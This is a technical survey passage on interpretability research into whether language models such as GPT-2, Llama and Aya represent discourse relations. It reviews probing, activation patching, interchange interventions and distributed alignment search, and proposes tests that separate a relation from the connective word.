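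Researchers could work out what these edges do by adding them back to the newspaper circuit one at a time. If the edge between the two heads fixed the circuit's result on the clay item, but the circuit got the item right without it once someone restored the missing "I", that would be evidence that the edge helps track the speaker.

### Sentence pairs without a connective

The trial with pairs such as "Girls like math" and "Boys like sports" is especially relevant to whether the circuits respond only to words, because the pairs have no connective. GPT-4o-mini wrote them to cover four kinds of social bias, with instructions to make them coherent but leave the relation open. In one pair about age, a young artist paints a canvas and an older man updates his weather journal.

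Miao and Kan found that disrupting comparison circuits changed the completions faster than disrupting equivalence or conjunction circuits. If the comparison circuits carried only the identity of a connective, disrupting them should have made little difference, so at least some of their edges must do something else. Those edges could carry information about a contrast, but they could also carry the topic of the first sentence, which the model needs for almost any continuation.

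The trial can't distinguish these possibilities because all the examples put two people or groups side by side. It needs a second set of examples with a different unmarked relation, such as "Max fell. John pushed him." If contingency circuits had the fastest effect on unmarked causes and comparison circuits on unmarked contrasts, that would be good evidence that the circuits respond to relations even when there is no connective. If comparison circuits were fastest on both, that would probably just mean they contain more edges that carry content. The Penn corpus already has thousands of labelled implicit relations that researchers could use.

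Miao and Kan describe the result as a possible bias towards contrastive interpretations. People might well read "Girls like math. Boys like sports." as a contrast too, so calling this a bias would require a comparison with human readers.

### Probing attention across languages

Circuits from one family of tuned models provide little evidence about whether other models contain information about discourse relations. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 23 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. They converted the labels of four annotation frameworks into a single set of 17 and used 224,281 labelled relations in 13 languages.

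The probes use attention scores because attention is the only way a transformer moves information between positions. For each head, Eichin and colleagues recorded the highest score within the first span, within the second, and between the two. These three scores per head would give 1,152 numbers for each relation in a model the size of GPT-2 medium. A small neural network then predicted the label from these numbers.

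| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.0% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-72B | 56.9% |
| Probe on Llama-3.2-1B | 46.3% |
| Probe on Llama-3.2-3B | 49.1% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-70B | 56.1% |
| Probe on Aya-23-35B | 58.2% |
| Dedicated classifier, one for all datasets | 47.9% |
| Dedicated classifier, one for each dataset | 65.7% |

Within the Llama and Qwen families, accuracy rose by about six or seven percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Multilingual training also seemed to help, since Aya-23-35B outperformed models twice its size. However, larger models have more heads, so their probes receive more input features, with ten times as many for Llama-3.1-70B as for Llama-3.2-1B. Probing the same number of heads in every model would show how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

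Eichin and colleagues also probed each layer of Aya-23-35B. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15 of 40. In the higher layers, it fell by almost half for Turkish and Thai, but by only 5–10% for the groups of European languages. Adversative relations, which include concession and contrast, were among the easiest to identify, with accuracy peaking around layers 10 to 20. Explanation and evaluation were difficult to identify at every layer.

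This only loosely fits Miao and Kan's finding about the middle layers. The models are very different, and a probe can identify a relation in a layer that doesn't affect the choice of continuation.

For most languages, a probe trained on all 13 languages did at least as well as one trained on that language alone. A probe trained only on English reached 49% on Spanish and 48.2% on Portuguese, so it can't depend entirely on particular English words. But a multilingual model may process "because" and its Spanish equivalent similarly, and the probe could detect that shared pattern.

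*Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem with probes for grammatical categories, which may identify individual words and get the category right as a by-product. The most useful test here would be on relations without a connective, but Eichin and colleagues don't report separate results for them.

Differences between the datasets may give a probe another shortcut. For example, the unified set puts Penn's "conjunction" under "topic change". A probe that detected Penn-style text could raise its accuracy by predicting "topic change" often.

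### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Patching shows whether the output depends on a value, but often leaves unclear what the value contains. A probe can test a specific idea about its content. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the two methods can give opposite results in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the values for parts of the image that contained objects, but patching those values had no effect. In the middle layers, patching the values for those parts changed the model's answer, though probes could recover little about the count from them.

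Barez and colleagues argue that an accurate probe may not reveal what a model uses, because the probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, a flexible probe may fit noise, and later layers may not use the information. Unused information can persist in a transformer because what one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless another layer cancels it. In "Bob is hungry, but the", for example, a probe may still be able to identify "but" at its own position after the last layer, where that information can no longer affect the word predicted after "the".

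*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured this gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The researchers split the model's internal values into features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers changed up to 27% of the outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

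The gap between what can be read from a model's internal values and what the model uses also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept's parent category can be read from the internal values of all four models tested. But changing the corresponding values in Qwen3 14B often had only a weak effect on the predicted words. So even if a probe can identify concession in Aya-23-35B, the model may not use that information to choose the words after "although".

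Probing and patching the same component would show more about what it does than comparing lists of edges. For head 19.9, researchers could train a probe to detect whether Arg1 is about the speaker or someone else, then change only the part of the head's output that the probe uses. If GPT-2 then assigned a higher probability to an ending about a different person, that would be direct evidence that the head helps track who the text is about.

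## Separating the relation from the word

If an internal value represents a discourse relation, copying it from one sentence into another should change the second sentence's continuation in a predictable way. To work out the prediction, researchers can write the hypothesis as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one:

$$R = f(\text{Conn}, \text{arguments}) \qquad \text{continuation} = g(R, \text{Arg1})$$

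Here $R$ is the relation. For "Bob is hungry, but", the first rule sets $R$ to concession, and the second combines concession with Bob's hunger to select an obstacle to eating. A word like "because" almost determines $R$ by itself, but with "since" or no connective, the arguments have to determine $R$.

The rival hypotheses also have causal models. In the polarity-switch model, the middle variable has only two values, "keep" and "reverse". The word-association model has no middle variable, because the connective directly raises the scores of certain words.

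### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests a causal model by giving one of its variables the value it has for a different input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a pair of inputs, a base and a source. Researchers first calculate what the causal model would output for the base if $R$ had its value from the source. Then they copy the part of the language model that supposedly holds $R$ from the source run into the base run, and check whether the language model's output matches the causal model's. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs that match.

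In most of the patching experiments on connectives, the two texts share Arg1, so a successful patch produces the other text's answer. In an interchange intervention, the source text can be about a different subject. The predicted ending may then be one that the model wouldn't choose in either unpatched run, so the patch can't produce it by copying a finished answer.

Copying a whole vector would also transfer everything else stored at that position. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a smaller part to copy. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used a version that copies a single number:

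$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

Here $b$ and $s$ are the vectors from the base and source runs, and $a$ is a unit vector. Suppose $b = (2, 1)$, $s = (0, 5)$ and $a = (0.6, 0.8)$. Along $a$, the base has a value of 2 and the source a value of 4. The patch adds the difference of 2 along $a$, giving $b' = (3.2, 2.6)$. Its value along $a$ is now 4, and its value at right angles to $a$ hasn't changed.

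DAS learns the direction $a$ by gradient descent, keeping the language model's weights fixed. It adjusts $a$ until the patched model gives the outputs that the causal model predicts for a set of training pairs. A single number may not be enough to distinguish 13 relations, but DAS can learn several directions at once.

### Patching from Tom to Bob

Suppose researchers have learned a direction from sentences with "so" and "but". The base is "Bob is hungry, but", and the model can choose from three endings: "he goes to the canteen", "the canteen is closed" and "he missed breakfast". The researchers patch the value at the connective from two sources.

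| What the patched value holds | Source: "Tom was tired, therefore" | Source: "Tom was tired because" |
|---|---|---|
| The relation | he goes to the canteen | he missed breakfast |
| A polarity setting | an ending that fits "keep" | the same ending as for "therefore" |
| The identity of the word | whatever usually follows "therefore" | whatever usually follows "because" |
| Tom's situation | something about sleep | something about sleep |
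| Nothing the model uses | the canteen is closed | the canteen is closed |

The relation hypothesis and the polarity switch both predict that Bob goes to the canteen after the "therefore" patch, so that patch can't separate them. The "because" patch can, since a "keep" setting doesn't determine whether the model gives a result or a reason. However, a direction learned only from "so" and "but" may not capture that distinction, so the training pairs for this test should include "because".

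Leaving "therefore" out of the training pairs makes it harder, but not impossible, for the patch to succeed through word association. Language models usually start with similar vectors for words that occur in similar contexts, so a direction that separates "so" from "but" may also separate "therefore" from "however" before the first layer. Researchers should also try the patch on those starting vectors. If it works equally well there, the transfer may reflect only the similarity of the words.

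Patching experiments also need a source prompt that should have no effect, such as "Tom was tired, yet". If patching from it stops the model from choosing the closed canteen, the patch is probably just disrupting the computation. When the model chooses from a list of options, as in CuDR, the order of the options also has to vary.

An intermediate IIA is hard to interpret. Suppose a third of the sources express concession, a third result and a third reason. A polarity switch would give the right ending for every concession. It would give the same ending for result and reason, so it would be right for about half of those sources. Its IIA would be 67%, twice the 33% expected by chance, even if the model had no representation of result or reason.

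Li and colleagues suggest looking for groups of inputs within which patches succeed in both directions. When they tried to isolate Llama-3.1-8B's representation of the language spoken in a city, the IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. A polarity switch for connectives would produce a similar pattern, with patches succeeding between "so" and "but" and failing between "so" and "because".

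### Five tests

The table gives the predictions for tests in which researchers learn directions from some sentences and patch them in others.

| Test | Word association | Polarity switch | Relation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from "so" and "but", test on "therefore" and "however" | Little transfer, unless the words start out similar | Transfer | Transfer | Proposal |
| Compare "since" meaning "because" with "since" meaning "after" | Same value | Same value ("keep") | Different values | Proposal, with a related result for "and" |
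| Use a source with no connective, such as "Max fell. John pushed him." | No effect | At most "keep" | Same effect as "because" | Proposal, with one partial trial |
| Swap "because" and "so" | The ending changes | The ending stays the same | The ending changes | Data exist, but no separate result |
| Put invented words in the arguments | Little effect | Effect for "but", none for "because" and "so" | Effect for all three | Run on behaviour only |

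No published study seems to have run any of these tests in full as an interchange intervention on discourse relations. The swap between "because" and "so" is the easiest to run, since Miao and Kan already have the pairs, although they averaged the results for these pairs with those for swaps to other connectives.

Even with a clear result on "because" and "so", the direction might encode only the order of events, since "because" usually introduces the earlier event and "so" the later one. Researchers could check this by patching from "previously" and "then". If "previously" made the model choose "he missed breakfast" as often as "because" did, the direction would represent time more than cause.

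In "Since Tom is tall, he", "since" has to give a reason, because the first clause can hardly mark a starting point in time, while in "Since Monday, he" it has to be about time. The internal values at "Since" are identical in the two texts because the model hasn't processed the words that follow. A difference can appear only at later positions, such as the comma, so researchers should patch there. The word itself can't explain a difference at those positions, but the content of the clause still might. The result would be stronger if the value from the "tall" sentence had the same effect as one from a sentence with "because".

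Miao and Kan's trial with pairs without a connective covered only contrasts. A more informative experiment would use a pair that readers can interpret either way, such as "Ann shouted. Ben left." Ben may have left because Ann shouted, or Ann may have shouted because Ben left. Researchers could copy the value from "Max fell. John pushed him." into this pair and ask the model which event came first. If the value represents a reason given in the second sentence, the model should answer that Ben left first. Here too, they would have to rule out the possibility that the direction carries only time order.

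*WUGNECTIVES* has suitable sentences for the test with invented words. The models it tested performed at chance on concession, so researchers would have to begin with causal connectives or find a model that passes the behavioural test on both causal and concessive ones.

### Two uses of "and"

The closest existing result on a single ambiguous connective comes from a study of grammar, *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026). It compares sentences such as "I know what she looked down and saw", which most people accept, with "I know what he hates art and loves", which sounds wrong. In both, "what" is the object of the second verb. People seem to accept this more readily when the two verbs describe roughly a single event.

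Twenty-five language models showed a similar pattern, and their correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. In three small models, including GPT-2, Boguraev and Mahowald used DAS to find directions that make a model treat an unacceptable sentence as acceptable. They trained each direction on some verb phrases, tested it on others, and compared it with a control direction trained on flipped labels. They then looked at where a large collection of unrelated text fell along these directions. This led them to hypothesize that the models represent "and" differently when it links dependent events than when it only adds one thing to another.

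This is some evidence that a connective's internal value reflects more than its identity. But Boguraev and Mahowald chose the directions for their effect on grammar. The value at "and" could also contain information about the first verb, which comes before it, and many of the more acceptable phrases begin with a verb that takes no object, such as "looked down". A test on discourse relations would have to keep the first verb the same, for instance by comparing "She fell and broke her arm" with "She fell and he laughed", and patch after the second verb.

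### A precedent from syntax

An earlier study by Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald is a more complete example of how to run these tests. They tested whether language models process different filler–gap constructions in the same way. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" (the filler) is the object of "liked", leaving a gap where the object would normally be, so a full stop can follow "liked". In "I know that the man liked", the verb still needs an object, such as "him".

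Linguists think several constructions share this structure although their wording differs. Boguraev and colleagues tested seven, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked". They wrote templates for each, with one or two clauses and with a person or a thing as the filler.

They trained directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh, holding out each construction in turn, at every layer of Pythia-1.4B and each position from the filler onwards. The training set for each construction had 200 sentences and their matching pairs, and the test set had 400. A direction that carried only information specific to the wording of the six constructions should have failed on the seventh.

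Two control tasks guarded against simpler explanations. One was subject–verb agreement ("The boy is", "The boys are"), which also connects distant words but has no gap. The other used verbs with and without objects, and had the same possible continuations as the filler–gap sentences. At every position in the one-clause sentences, patches had significantly larger effects on the held-out constructions than on either control.

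The score measures how much the patch favours the continuation that fits the source over the one that fits the base. The researchers' regression coefficients imply these average scores:

| Test sentences | Patch at the filler | Patch at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction used in training, same kind of filler | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Construction used in training, other kind of filler | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Held-out construction, same kind of filler | 2.0 | 10.8 |
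| Held-out construction, other kind of filler | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, moving to a new construction lowers the score by only about 6%. Changing the filler from a person to a thing, for example by replacing "who" with "what", lowers it by 39%, even though standard accounts give both sentences the same structure. So even where there is good evidence for a shared mechanism, the specific words still matter. Weaker transfer from "so" to "therefore" would not by itself refute the relation hypothesis. It would have to be compared with transfer to tasks that don't involve the relation.

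Directions learned from common constructions tended to transfer more widely, and directions learned elsewhere tended to transfer better to rare constructions, though both patterns had exceptions. The same may be true of connectives, so researchers should test transfer from common words like "so" to rare ones like "consequently", and from rare words to common ones.

Transfer from one-clause to two-clause sentences was weaker. The strong effect at the first few positions is little evidence of transfer, because the two kinds of sentence are still indistinguishable there. The effect then dropped at the first verb and recovered only towards the second. Similarly, a direction that works for "Bob is hungry, so he" may not work for "Bob is hungry, so Ann said that he".

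### Across languages

A connective and its translation are usually spelled differently, so a direction that transfers between languages is unlikely to depend on a particular word. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 15 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They studied subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender, and filler–gap sentences, though not every language has all three.

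Directions learned in one language had larger effects in the other languages than on the controls. One control paired the same sentences with ungrammatical continuations, such as "dog" and "run" after "The men beside the car". Another tested each direction on a different grammatical phenomenon. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax at all nine positions examined across the three phenomena.

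The sentences about pronouns contain a connective. The next word should be "he" after "James lied because" and "she" after "Mary lied because". The researchers patched at "because" and its translations, but both sentences have the same connective, so the direction carries the person's gender and provides no evidence about causation.

To turn this into a test of discourse relations, researchers could learn a direction from English "so" and "but" and apply it to Italian "quindi" and "ma". Success would rule out a dependence on English spelling, but not a shared entry for words that are translations of each other. Boguraev and colleagues considered the same alternative for their own results and argued against it partly by using new continuations after the same sentences. The test for connectives would also need Italian sentences that express the relation without a connective.

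### Maps that are too flexible

DAS learns a map between variables in a causal model and values inside the language model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can match any algorithm to any neural network that solves the task.

The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that every possible output is produced by some internal state. A powerful enough map can then recover the input from the state, compute what the algorithm would do, and convert the state into one that makes the network produce that output. The network appears to follow the algorithm even though the map is computing it. For connectives, such a map could make the same model match both the polarity switch and the relation hypothesis.

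This also works in practice. On the indirect object task, Sutter and colleagues used a complex non-linear map to reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task.

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as the single direction in the filler–gap study. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps approached perfect IIA only once the model had finished training, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance. But IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task by itself. A simple map could also miss a relation that the model represents in a more complex way.

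Requiring a linear map offers less protection against spurious results than it may seem, because CuDR has only 13 original connectives and GPT-2 medium represents each token with 1,024 numbers. If the vectors for these connectives are linearly independent, as is very likely, then for any split of the connectives into two groups, however arbitrary, some direction separates the groups. A direction that also changes the model's answers in the right way is harder to find, but success on the connectives used in training would still be weak evidence that the direction represents the relation.

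The stronger reply is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even their flexible map did poorly. For discourse relations, the test set should use topics and connectives that were not in the training set. Many published tests would vary only the topic, so they couldn't detect a map that has memorised a list of connectives.

Success on new material can be misleading without good controls. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B meant to isolate the effect of high or low authority on the model's answers to questions about colours. Directions were learned from 36 subjects and tested on 24 new ones. Using more directions increased the effect on the new subjects, but the extra directions failed controls with shuffled authority labels, so there was no good evidence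 that they represented authority.

A similar control for connectives would deliberately group them wrongly, putting "so" with "however" and "but" with "therefore". Researchers would train a direction on these mixed groups and test it on "thus" and "yet". If it controlled the endings just as effectively as one trained on the correct groups, the correct direction's success would not be specific to the relation.

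### More than one explanation

Several explanations can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR ("exclusive or"). The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could check every possible circuit.

Eighty-five circuits computed the function perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. Two candidate algorithms could be matched to the network in 159 ways with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Larger networks had many more explanations, and choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one.

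XOR is especially relevant because the polarity switch combines "not" and the connective in the same way. If so many explanations fit a network with a handful of neurons that computes XOR, a perfect match in LLaMA would not guarantee that the model computes the function as the researchers suppose.

If 85 circuits offer different explanations but all contain a value that works for new connectives, unmarked pairs and both senses of "since", researchers can conclude that the model represents the relation without choosing between them. They need to choose if one explanation contains such a value and another contains only the identity of each word. The five tests are useful because those two explanations predict different results.

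Testing several relations at once should also help. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on more logic functions at the same time, the number of valid explanations fell, up to about four functions. A single procedure that must account for reason, result, concession and example is more constrained than one that covers only "so" and "yet". The networks were very small, so the size of this effect in language models is unknown.

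### From pairs of clauses to whole texts

Passing all five tests would show only that a model can represent the relation between two stretches of text. In a longer text, the model would also have to work out which earlier passage a sentence relates to. "So he went home" might give the result of the previous sentence, or of something three paragraphs earlier. CuDR avoids this problem because Arg1 comes immediately before the connective.

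Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, studied this larger structure in text that models write while working through a problem. They divided each text into steps and drew labelled links from earlier steps to later ones. Some of their 14 labels resemble ordinary discourse relations, such as giving an example or restating something, while others are specific to reasoning, such as starting to verify an earlier result. Human annotators agreed closely on 31 texts, and Gemini models then annotated another 1,260.

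Lee and colleagues compared these links with a measure of how much each step influences later ones. To compute it, they blocked the model from attending to one step and recorded how much its word predictions changed in a later step. If the model's internal dependencies followed the structure of the text, linked steps should have had the highest scores.

For QwQ-32B's solutions to competition mathematics problems, the scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than assuming that each step relates to the ones just before it. Most of the agreement therefore seems to come from how close the steps are, since nearby steps tend both to influence each other and to be related.

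QwQ-32B could still represent the text's structure despite this finding. Blocking one step may have little effect if a later step has already repeated its result. The links also contain errors, as the best Gemini model reached an F1 of only 0.65 against the human annotations. A more direct test would compare linked and unlinked pairs of steps that are equally far apart. If the linked steps still influenced each other more, distance couldn't explain the difference.

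Interchange interventions could also test which events the model links. Researchers could write a text in which "so he went home" might follow from either of two earlier events, then try to patch the value that determines which one the model treats as the cause. The relation would be "result" either way, so a change in the model's answer would have to come from the structure of the text, not the connective.
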